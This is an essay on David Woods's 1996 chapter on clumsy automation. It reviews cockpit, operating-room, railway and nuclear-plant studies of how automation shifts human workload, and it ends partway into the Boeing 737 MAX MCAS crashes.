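# David D. Woods's "Decomposing Automation" (1996) and the Idea of Clumsy Automation

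## The 1996 chapter and its argument about automation and human work

"Decomposing Automation: Apparent Simplicity, Real Complexity" is a chapter by David D. Woods in the 1996 collection *Automation and Human Performance*, edited by Parasuraman and Mouloua. Its central claim is that automating part of a job changes people's work instead of removing it. Woods worked at Ohio State University in cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies how people solve problems with the help of tools. He also took up the term "clumsy automation", which the aviation researcher Earl Wiener had coined for machines that help when people have time to spare but add work when they are busy.

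Much of the argument had appeared two years earlier, partly in the same words, in *Behind Human Error*. In that book, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) examined accidents that investigators blame on human error, and argued that clumsy uses of computers create the conditions for some of those errors. They focused on practitioners, the people who do the work and are responsible for it, such as pilots and anaesthetists.

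### Earlier doubts about automation

By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what airline pilots did by hand. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, thought the question had become whether a machine should do a given cockpit task, rather than whether it could. They doubted that automating a task always made flying safer overall, and suspected that flight decks might already be more automated than was best. Wiener taught management science at the University of Miami and, according to Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013), became known for riding in cockpit jump seats to watch airline crews at work.

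Neither man was hostile to automation. They judged the ground proximity warning system, an alarm against flying into terrain, a clear success despite its frequent false alarms, because such accidents had fallen dramatically since its introduction in 1974. They also expected automation to save a lot of fuel. But their accident cases included one in which a safety device led a crew into the error it was meant to prevent. The Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, carried a device that sensed a loss of engine power on takeoff and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, so that a hurried crew would not shut down the wrong engine. Shortly after one of these aircraft left Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still producing thrust, and the aircraft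 ditched in the Pacific with loss of life.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used "irony" for circumstances that combine to produce the opposite of what one would expect. Designers who think the human operator unreliable try to remove him, but leave him whatever they could not work out how to automate. His job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People do both badly under these conditions because manual skill fades without use, and even a well-motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Takeover also tends to come when something has already gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. *The ironies of human factors*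 (2025) gives first place to Bainbridge's further point that the operator's contribution matters more as the control system becomes more advanced.

Bainbridge wrote mostly about an operator who must step in when automatic control fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. The later work covers a wider range of problems, including those that arise when machines do exactly what their engineers built them to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that developers often responded to evidence of such problems by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That may well have been true, but it does little to address the problem if the design itself creates work that nobody planned for.

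### What "decomposing" means

Decomposing automation means taking apart what looks like a single change. When a hospital buys a patient monitor, or an airline buys an aircraft with a new computer, one device seems simply to have replaced another. Woods examined the effects of such a change along several dimensions at once. The fullest list is in *Behind Human Error*, where Woods and colleagues name four changes that computers bring at the same time.

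Computers collect and transmit far more data than people had before, but people's ability to interpret it has not grown to match. The surplus is worst when something abnormal happens. Computers also put this data on a single screen, with windows, menus and a choice of displays, so the user has more options but sees less at a glance. Machines that diagnose, advise or act change the make-up of the team, because a person who used to do a job now supervises a machine doing it. Finally, computers tighten coupling, which is how closely the parts of a system are linked, so that a change in one affects others. Faults then spread further, and their symptoms may appear in a part that seems unrelated to the cause.

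The chapter's example of multiplying options is the airliner cockpit, where the computers offer at least five ways of changing altitude, at different levels of automation. The pilot can pick whichever suits the moment, but Woods and colleagues, who use the same example, list what the pilot must know to do so. Each way of changing altitude has its own mode, a setting that determines how the machine behaves and what an input does. Unlike a pilot with a single lever for climbing and descending, the pilot has to learn what each mode does, when to use it and how to pass smoothly from one to another, and has to keep track of which one is active. Five modes allow, in principle, twenty different switches from one to another.

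The 1994 book gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Someone who sets an old clock with hands may be a few minutes out. A digital clock removes that imprecision, but its owner can confuse the morning and evening modes and set the alarm exactly twelve hours wrong. Wiener described the same trade-off in one of the mock laws that Aviation Week printed after his death: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a large error, which for an alarm clock would be something like a missed train.

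### The substitution assumption

All of this counts against the substitution assumption, a belief Woods and his colleagues kept running into, which holds that a machine can replace a person at a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Designers can apply it by listing what people do better and what machines do better, then assigning tasks one by one. Bainbridge already considered such lists insufficient because they don't cover how the person and the computer will work together afterwards. Woods and colleagues objected more broadly that new technology brings new ways of doing things, even where it seems only to replace paper with a screen. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) still named "substitution myths" as what keeps engineers from using what researchers have learned.

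Bainbridge explains much of why taking away one task disturbs the others. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps a running picture of it in his head, made up of earlier predictions and decisions. The picture is a by-product of controlling the plant, and lists of the operator's tasks leave it out. Operators at manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. When automatic control takes over the adjustments, the operator loses this picture, although he still needs it to judge whether the plant is working properly.

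Automation also creates new work, such as set-up. The flight management computer flies a route that pilots enter by keyboard. To enter it, they must type a series of keystrokes on several display pages, in the right form. Mistakes in these entries can go unnoticed for some time. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who entered their starting latitude into a navigation computer as north instead of south. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error before takeoff, and the crew had to fly back because they could not reset the system in the air.

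Practitioners also have more to monitor, because they now watch the machine as well as the aircraft or the patient. When monitoring fails, the result may be an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its users did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than from their displays, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which they thought it would level off. By then there might be little time left to recover. Pilots told them that cockpit automation was powerful, sometimes silent, and hard to direct when time was short. These complaints concern observability, which is how easily a person can tell from the available data what a machine is doing and will do next, and directability, which is how easily a person can change what it is doing without taking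 over the whole task.

Coordination takes effort of its own. Crew members have to tell the machine what they intend and keep each other informed. Keeping each other informed is harder when they work through keyboards and screens, because a pilot who sees a colleague's hand on a lever can guess what he is doing, but can tell much less from watching him type.

People also have to learn how the system works and how to operate it in different situations. In Woods and Sarter's paraphrase, airline training managers told them, among other things, that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off." Airlines under commercial pressure tended to cut training time when automation arrived, although the new role required more knowledge. Bainbridge had already thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so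 rarely get to practise on the real system.

The chapter points out the irony that manufacturers generally justify and market devices by promising to reduce workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's time and attention, and to improve performance, while field studies had linked the same features to harder mental work and to errors. The 1994 book lists the usual promises as less skill needed, more attention free for the job, better efficiency and fewer mistakes. Manufacturers can make these promises in good faith. A device can reduce work in the demonstration and on most days after that, and still fail the people who bought it because of when the work falls.

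### Clumsy automation and the escalation principle

Woods and colleagues trace the term "clumsy automation" to Wiener's 1989 work. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was then an advanced aircraft, with computer screens in place of many dials. The pilots were enthusiastic about it but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. Wiener later wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that physical work had decreased while planning, choosing and monitoring had increased, and that total workload rose in some cases and fell in others.

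Woods and colleagues define clumsy automation as poor coordination between person and machine in which the benefits come in quiet periods and the burdens come in busy or critical ones. Wiener's setting was the cockpit, but *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* applies the term to computers in heart surgery. Pilots made a similar complaint. Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck*, which reviews a June 1995 paper, remarks that the flight management system "makes life easy when there's nothing to do anyway" but can create work at other times, such as when a crew gets a sudden runway change.

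One could take this for bad luck, or for careless design in a few products. Woods and his colleagues thought the pattern had a general cause, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. The worse the trouble, or the faster the tempo (the pace at which events require a response), the more mental work and communication people need to cope. *Behind Human Error* has the same relationship without the name. The claim about timing follows from it in a few steps:

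1. Work in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres comes in waves. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe calmer stretches in which people largely set their own pace, and busy ones in which events set it and performance matters more.
2. In a busy stretch people have to monitor more, redirect their attention more often, find more information and talk to each other more. This is the escalation principle at work.
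3. Some of the extra communication is with the machine. A pilot who receives a new route must enter it in the flight management computer and check that the computer has the right one.
4. Whatever effort the machine takes to operate will therefore tend to bunch in the busy stretch, on top of the work that the trouble itself has created.

That explains the burdens. Woods and colleagues note that engineers often design new technology around textbook situations, which helps explain why the benefits come in quiet periods. In a textbook flight, the pilots program the route early and the computer then flies it, so the help comes while things are going to plan. People may also refuse the help when they are under pressure. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

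Woods and Sarter also state the principle conditionally: if a device is a burden to use, the burden will tend to fall at the worst time. A device that crews do not have to operate creates no workload that could escalate. Wiener and Curry mention the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation too quick for a pilot to control. Crews do not adjust it, and it requires no more of their attention in a storm than in still air.

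There was also evidence that automation can help most when people are busiest. Bainbridge reviewed experiments in which people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots planned more deeply with autopilot than without it during an aircraft emergency, presumably because it freed them to think, but less deeply with it when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft. These results do not contradict the escalation principle, but they rule out the reading that all automation must be clumsy. Judging a particular device therefore requires comparing how much work it takes over in busy periods with how much it adds.

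### Why an average can mislead

In an invented example, a practitioner's hour contains 50 quiet minutes and 10 busy ones, and workload is expressed as a percentage of the person's capacity. A new device halves the workload in the quiet minutes but adds 25 percentage points in the busy ones.

| | Quiet, 50 minutes | Busy, 10 minutes | Average over the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 40% | 80% | 46.7% |
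| With the device | 20% | 105% | 34.2% |

Weighting each load by its minutes gives an average of 46.7 without the device, (50 × 40 + 10 × 80) ÷ 60, and 34.2 with it, (50 × 20 + 10 × 105) ÷ 60. By this measure, the device has removed more than a quarter of the work. But during the busy minutes, the practitioner, who used to have a fifth of his capacity in reserve, now has more to do than he can manage.

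The average is a remarkably poor detector of the problem. The device saves 20 points in each of 50 minutes, which is 1,000 point-minutes, and spread over the 10 busy minutes that would balance an extra 100 points. The busy load could climb from 80% to almost 180% before the hourly average showed any worsening. In general the average falls whenever

added busy load < saved quiet load × (quiet minutes ÷ busy minutes).

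The rarer emergencies are, the more overload can go unnoticed in an average of workload. This is a problem because the practitioner is there to handle those emergencies.

A load of 105% of capacity for 10 minutes leaves half a minute's work undone, which an office worker would clear as soon as the rush ended. A pilot close to landing may not have that choice, because a check that comes a minute late can be useless. The calculation is also simplified. It treats capacity as fixed and adds loads together, whereas real people hurry, drop less important tasks, or do some of them ahead of time. Practitioners also change a device, or their own way of working, to cope with its burdens, which Woods and colleagues call tailoring. They judge a design by how it affects the low and high periods and the practitioner's ability to manage the load between them. Wiener and Curry came close to this view in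 1980, when they advised designers to keep peaks of task demand from becoming excessive. They added that a computer has great difficulty sensing when a person has too much to do.

### A limit on the argument

Woods and colleagues saw technology as a kind of power that people can use skilfully or clumsily. They anticipated the conclusion that pilots and doctors were better off with the old equipment, and rejected it: "We are not advocating abandonment of advanced computer-based technology." They also warned against treating the alarm-clock example as a reason to accept or refuse a new device. Woods, Dekker and colleagues kept the point in a later edition, which again attributes the trouble to how designers use the technical possibilities, given what the work requires.

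They also declined to blame either the device or its user. A feature counts as a flaw, they argued, because of how it affects people's thinking and behaviour in a particular setting, so nobody can find it by inspecting the device alone. The claim about timing makes this argument testable, because an observer can measure the quiet and busy periods separately. Without that claim, any success could count as skilful use and any failure as clumsy use, so the argument would fit every outcome and predict nothing. The result still depends on the setting. In the invented example, a practitioner whose busy minutes began at 60% of capacity would reach 85% with the same device, and would cope.

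## What researchers saw in cockpits and operating rooms

Wiener's term came out of fieldwork with airline crews. For *Human factors in cockpit automation* (1985), he followed two groups of experienced DC-9 pilots as they moved to the DC-9-80, a version of the airliner with automatic throttles, automatic brakes and digital flight guidance. His later study of Boeing 757 crews included surveys in 1986 and 1987. Among volunteers with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods reproduce these figures and quote the three questions Wiener thought crews asked most often in automated cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

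### Why the work piles up near the airport

Wiener found that Boeing 757 crews had less time to look outside in the terminal area, the busy airspace around an airport. He also found that air traffic control limited their use of the aircraft's advanced features, especially vertical navigation, which flies a programmed climb or descent. Both problems probably arise from late changes to the crew's instructions. Controllers merge aircraft from several directions into one line for the runway by giving crews new altitudes, speeds and headings at short notice. Any of these changes can make the programmed descent wrong. To correct it, a pilot must go back through the display pages and retype the figures, mostly while looking down at a keyboard. The same correction takes as many keystrokes during cruise, but the crew has minutes to spare then.

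Sarter and Woods wanted to know what the surprises were. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, with Wiener's two statements and a request to describe incidents in detail. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them and 45% that it had modes they did not understand. Two-thirds of the pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed with the statement about modes, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours. But an airline pilot needs more than a year to gain that much experience.

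Data entry problems accounted for 54 of the incident reports. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use at the time, so a format that worked in one aircraft could fail in another. The pilot then got an "Invalid Entry" message that didn't help find the right format. This often happened under time pressure, and it sometimes contributed to a crew flying at the wrong altitude. It is also the easiest problem to fix, since an airline could install a single version across its fleet.

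Vertical navigation produced the most reports, including 38 about how the computer calculated and flew a descent. In one incident, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. This happened without any equipment failure, because the crew had left out one entry during the cruise, when they had time to make it. They had to deal with the result when they had much less time.

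### How pilots miss a mode change

Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. The flight management computer and its autopilot switch modes by themselves when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a chosen altitude, or when the pilot's settings would make it fly dangerously slow or fast. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the system stops following the requested rate of climb to keep the aircraft from slowing too much. The mode change appears as a short label on a display in front of the pilot.

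Pilots can miss the mode label even though it is in plain view. Sarter and Woods point out that aircraft behaviour changes slowly for much of a flight, so pilots do not watch the labels constantly. They look when they expect a change, so a pilot who does not know the rule that triggers the change has no reason to look. On final approach, several changes can come within a short time, while the pilot is busy with other tasks.

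Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash at Bangalore as an example. The aircraft had a descent mode in which the engines went to idle and the automation maintained speed by lowering the nose, ignoring any altitude limits the crew had programmed. Pilots could activate it in three ways. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer from the pilot's actions that he did this without realising how close he was. If so, he had no reason to expect a new mode, because the design gave the same action different effects depending on a difference of a few feet. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

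Sarter also watched ten crews through fifteen simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. They picked up the basics quickly, and almost all the trouble with typing and finding data came in the first three of the six lessons she observed. In the last three, the pilots struggled with how the parts of the system affected each other. Some could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal takeoff but could not apply that knowledge to a takeoff they had to abandon. Many had learned recipes that worked without knowing why.

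### Twenty pilots between Los Angeles and San Francisco

For their third study, Sarter and Woods built a one-hour simulated flight around the problems they had found in the survey and the training sessions. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions during quiet stretches.

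Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about what the automation would do next.

| Task | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 |
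| Give the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the computer holds its target speed in a programmed descent | 9 |

The abandoned takeoff produced the most worrying result. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles are still pushing the engines towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out this step, though three of them remembered it when prompted. One of the four who included it did so because he thought it was standard procedure, and did not know what it was for.

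A pilot needs only one method that works, so the approach figure looks worse than it is. But seven pilots knew no working method, and another seven named one that would have worked and at least one that would have failed. In a real emergency, with another aircraft in the way, a pilot might not have time for a second attempt.

The observer also introduced failures into the simulation, including cutting off the glideslope at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope is the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the signal disappeared, so did its markers on the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at where the markers had been. People are evidently slow to notice when something disappears, and a flag showing that the signal was unreliable appeared only on a standby instrument.

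These results are only indirect evidence about the timing of workload, because the researchers told the pilots not to hurry. The errors therefore came mostly from gaps in knowledge, not from having too much to do. Such a gap would cause a pilot more trouble on a busy approach, where he has no time to work out the answer, but this experiment did not measure how much more.

### Escaping to simpler controls

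Pilots of the 737-300 spoke of "escaping" from the keyboard to a panel below the windscreen when things got too complicated or rushed. The panel has knobs for dialing in a single heading, speed or altitude, which the autopilot then holds. Pilots spoke of the panel and the keyboard as two systems, although they are parts of the same one. At the panel they were still using automation, but in a form that took less typing, let them keep their heads up, and mostly did nothing until they gave it another instruction.

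In the simulated flight, Sarter and Woods could see when pilots made this choice. At low altitude after takeoff, 93% of the experienced pilots used the panel to join a new course, and 79% used it for a climb at restricted speed. At 29,000 feet, when the instructor asked for an unplanned descent to avoid traffic, 79% used the computer. They explained that they had enough time at that altitude to program it, and that staying in one mode made it easier to keep track of what the aircraft was doing. The pilots used the more powerful tool when they had time and gave it up when they were busy. This is some of the best evidence for Wiener's pattern because it comes from what pilots did when they were free to choose.

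The six trainees were less consistent. Sarter and Woods's own figures don't support their claim that new pilots tended to pick the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Most trainees used the computer to join the new course, but all six used the panel for the climb and five used it for the descent. They seem to have matched the tool to the situation less well, without generally preferring more automation. They also forgot more often to activate a mode that would use the new values they had entered. Five of the six did this at least once, nine times in all, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots, once each. The buttons for the two modes that pilots most often forgot were on the panel, away from the keyboard where they had just been typing.

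### One screen in place of many

Richard Cook, a physician who worked with Woods at Ohio State, looked for the same pattern in heart surgery. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied the use of a new computerised patient monitor in 22 heart or chest operations. Most of these involved cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a heart-lung machine takes over the patient's circulation for part of the operation. The researchers began observing when the monitor was introduced and recorded, step by step, how the anaesthetists used it.

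Before the new monitor arrived, each measurement had its own device and display, so an anaesthetist always knew where to look for the blood pressure. The new system put the measurements on one screen, with windows to open and arrange and menus for choosing among them. Woods and colleagues describe how anaesthetists then had to call up related measurements one after another instead of seeing them side by side. They also had to tidy the screen occasionally, because windows could cover data they needed to watch, and remember where things were in the menus. Little of this extra work matters while the patient is stable, but when the patient's condition changes quickly, an anaesthetist needs more information and so has to operate the screen more, just when it is most important to watch the patient.

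The anaesthetists found ways around this, and the researchers' account of them is the most original part of the study. It describes two kinds of tailoring, which the forerunner paper *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* had already distinguished. The anaesthetists tailored the system by keeping the windows in one fixed arrangement, so that each measurement again had its own place. They tailored their own work by doing whatever the monitor required in calm periods, before they expected to be busy, and by sticking to a few set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus.

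The staff used a flexible machine to imitate the inflexible ones it had replaced. This was sensible, but they gave up much of the choice of displays that was supposed to be an advantage of the new system. It also hid the problem, because an administrator who visited after a few months would have seen staff working smoothly with the new equipment.

Combining measurements is not harmful in itself. *"Human Factors" Improve Safety; Anesthesia Applications Sought*, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's account of talks by Cook and others, also describes an experimental display that combined several measurements into a single polygon. Anaesthetists did better with it than with conventional displays, even after little practice. The polygon showed related data together, whereas the new monitor made people call them up one at a time.

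### Drugs from a device that seemed to be off

The most dangerous case involved infusion controllers, which regulate the flow of drugs into a patient's vein. During heart surgery, anaesthetists used them to give powerful drugs that control blood pressure and heart rate, and might have up to six set up at once. Woods and colleagues recount a series of incidents in which a controller delivered a drug, sometimes at a very high rate, when the physicians thought the device was off or had stopped.

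The user set the controller to a target in drops per minute. The device counted drops of fluid as they fell through a small chamber, compared the count with the target, and adjusted the flow. If it could not hold the target or detected one of several other faults, it was supposed to stop, sound an alarm and show a message. The whole interface was three buttons, each with several functions, and a small display.

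Alarms were very common, and the messages were hard to interpret. The same fault could produce different messages depending on the device's internal mode, which the display did not show. The device could also overshoot when the target rate was low, and it behaved erratically while staff were moving a patient. Physicians did not know about these behaviors. When one alarm followed another, physicians had great difficulty telling whether the device had delivered any of the drug between them.

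Alarms were most frequent as patients came off bypass, when the heart has to take over from the machine and the anaesthetist uses drugs to keep blood pressure and heart rate within safe limits. Physicians used the controllers most heavily at this stage. That probably explains much of the peak, because heavier use gives more occasions for a fault even if the device is no less reliable. Physicians also had the least time to work out what was wrong with the device at this stage, when they depended on it most.

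In the incidents, someone had assembled the equipment wrongly or the device had a fault, and the drug flowed, changing the patient's blood pressure or heart rate. Nothing visible suggested that the controller was delivering the drug, so the physicians looked for the cause elsewhere and treated the changes with other therapies. No patient was harmed. Staff knew that setup mistakes could cause trouble later and took precautions, but most of these did not work. Tailoring helped anaesthetists with the monitor because they could see what it was doing, but the controller's failures gave no sign, which made them much harder to guard against.

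### How far observation can take the argument

These studies are good at showing when a device adds work. An observer in the operating room can note that the anaesthetist turned to the menus just as the patient's blood pressure fell. An average over the whole operation would hide that timing. Observers also see adaptations that the people making them may no longer notice. A questionnaire asking anaesthetists whether they liked the new monitor would probably not have revealed that they had frozen its layout.

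Another weakness of opinion surveys is that the answers depend on more than the equipment. Wiener later followed Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757, in a study published in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999). Of 150 volunteers, 99 completed all three questionnaires. They started training with a far more positive attitude to automation than pilots in his earlier field studies. Wiener and his colleagues attributed this partly to automation's proven record, but also to rising morale at an airline recovering from bankruptcies and strikes, and to two popular managers. Hutchins (1999), who repeated part of the 1989 survey, found attitudes impressively stable over time and between US airlines. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless Continental's pilots were unusual.

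Pilots may also be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. After the simulated flight, one told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." The experienced pilots had more trouble than one would expect from the survey answers. Sarter and Woods concluded that surveys understate the problem, because pilots can avoid functions they don't understand and are rarely forced to use them.

These studies don't show how common clumsy automation is. Only 15% of the airline's pilots returned the questionnaire, and those with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply. It collected reports of surprises, with no count of the flights on which the computer worked as expected. The infusion study started from known incidents. The simulated flight was full of situations that had already caused trouble, so the 80% error rate for the abandoned takeoff doesn't apply to ordinary flying. The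 agreement between the three cockpit studies is also weaker support than it appears, because the researchers used the first two to write the script for the third.

The larger gap is that the researchers did not compare the new equipment with the old. They did not also watch pilots fly the same route in an older cockpit, or anaesthetists work with separate displays. Older devices had alarms and awkward controls too, so some of the work that observers saw around the new ones may have been there before. Sarter and Woods did compare experienced pilots with trainees, but that comparison is evidence about learning, not about whether the computer made the job harder overall.

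Sarter and Woods rejected a strict laboratory experiment because it would have removed the other tasks and the fast pace that make the computer hard to use. Woods argued that simple test situations may leave out parts of a problem or make them look less important than they are. In medicine, Cook, Potter and colleagues observed in *Evaluating the Human Engineering of Microprocessor-Controlled Operating Room Devices* (1991) that many people recognised poor design as a possible cause of operating-room incidents but few understood how to evaluate it. An engineer who tests one infusion controller on a bench, with one drug and no patient, could find that it regulates the flow well without learning what happens when six are running and two are sounding alarms.

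This is a convincing case for studying devices where people use them, but those studies can still use comparison groups. A hospital could put a new monitor in half of its cardiac operating rooms, keep the old displays in the rest, and have observers record the same things in both.

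## Later tests: experiments, air accidents and AI at work

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, provided a comparison that the cockpit and operating-room studies lacked. Expert railway signallers worked in a complex simulation at three levels of automation, under both normal and disrupted conditions. Signallers decide the order in which trains pass through junctions and keep them apart on the track. The paper cites both Wiener and the 1996 chapter on clumsy automation, and its comparison of normal and disrupted conditions is directly relevant to the claim that clumsy automation adds work when operators are already busy.

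At the lowest level, the signaller chose a route on a computer screen for every train. At the middle level, he could set up a fixed path that arriving trains followed, but had to cancel it whenever a train needed to go elsewhere. At the highest level, software called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains.

The signallers reported less workload at each higher level of automation, during both normal and disrupted running. Clumsy software should have helped when trains ran on time but got in the way when they did not. Performance also varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation.

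In earlier qualitative research, Balfe and her colleagues had instead found that automation reduced signallers' physical work but may have added mental work, because they had to anticipate what the software would do in order to control it. They got no relief during disruption. Both findings could be right, since a disruption on the real network may be messier than a simulated one. Signallers may also have clearer memories of the days when the software got in their way than of the days when it helped. The experiment is the better evidence on timing because it compared levels of automation directly, and it counts against expecting clumsiness wherever software is complex. However, Balfe and colleagues found that relatively few studies had measured workload at different levels of automation during disruption, and they cite one from 1994 in which automation may have increased workload.

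### What happens when the automation fails

Most laboratory experiments on automation have tested how people cope when it breaks down. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, sum up the pattern they expect with the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on.

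Some of the same researchers had tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of a step or takes on later steps. For example, a machine that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only suggests a diagnosis. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the rankings matched perfectly, −1 means one was the reverse of the other, and 0 means they were unrelated.

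| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence on workload is weak. Workload fell with more automation in six of the twelve experiments, showed no relation to it in four and rose strongly in two. The method also discards the size of each effect, so the table can't show how much work automation saved.

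The loss after a breakdown looked far worse, with a correlation of −0.90, in experiments where the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only interpreted information. If confirmed, this result would be a useful warning for designers, but it seems to come from only two experiments.

None of this tests the claim about timing. Clumsy automation occurs when the machine is working and the patient or the traffic is causing the trouble. The meta-analysis groups together all the periods when the automation worked, whether or not people were busy. The researchers also expected workload to fall only if the automation did not add demanding new tasks, and Wiener complained that it often did. Their results do support the broader claim that automation changes people's work, and in particular Bainbridge's point that people are badly prepared to take over.

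### Professionals in realistic control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that these results would carry over to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. When the automation was working, more of it went with better performance in one of these four experiments, worse in another and no difference in the other two.

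In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) revisit four simulator studies of industrial process control, which they describe as a "road to disillusionment". In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers expected operators to lose track of the plant. They searched performance data, video and interviews for such cases and selected 17 probable ones for experts to examine, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

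A 1998 study raised a more basic problem, which is how to measure the degree of automation in real work. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting what the automatic devices and the operators did, but they could get almost any classification depending on what they counted. If nobody can say which of two real jobs is more automated, a correlation with the degree of automation has little meaning outside the laboratory.

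The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness of the situation or how people handled failures. Most participants were engineers working alone, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

The second study used licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant, and became the main evidence in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the meta-analysis had found. The expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

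Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the computerised procedures never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and software meant to help with faults might well be useful in that situation. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and its awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings fitted the trade-off, since they reported more trouble staying in touch with the process when more of it was automatic. But Wickens and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis lacked professionals doing realistic work, and they left open whether its results apply to such work.

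The experiment does not adequately test what happens when automation fails, for the reasons they give. It comes closer to testing the claim about timing, because the plant was in trouble while the software was still working. Under the escalation principle, any effort needed to run the software should have been concentrated then. The crews' workload ratings did not show this, though the crews found it harder to cooperate with the more automated versions. This is mild evidence against the claim, or at least against the idea that it applies to this software.

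### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong with the aircraft's attitude. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of 737.

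MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It could stop after 10 seconds but would start again five seconds later while the reading stayed high. Before the first crash, neither the manuals nor pilot training described MCAS by name, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The alert meant to show pilots when the left and right sensors gave different readings did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

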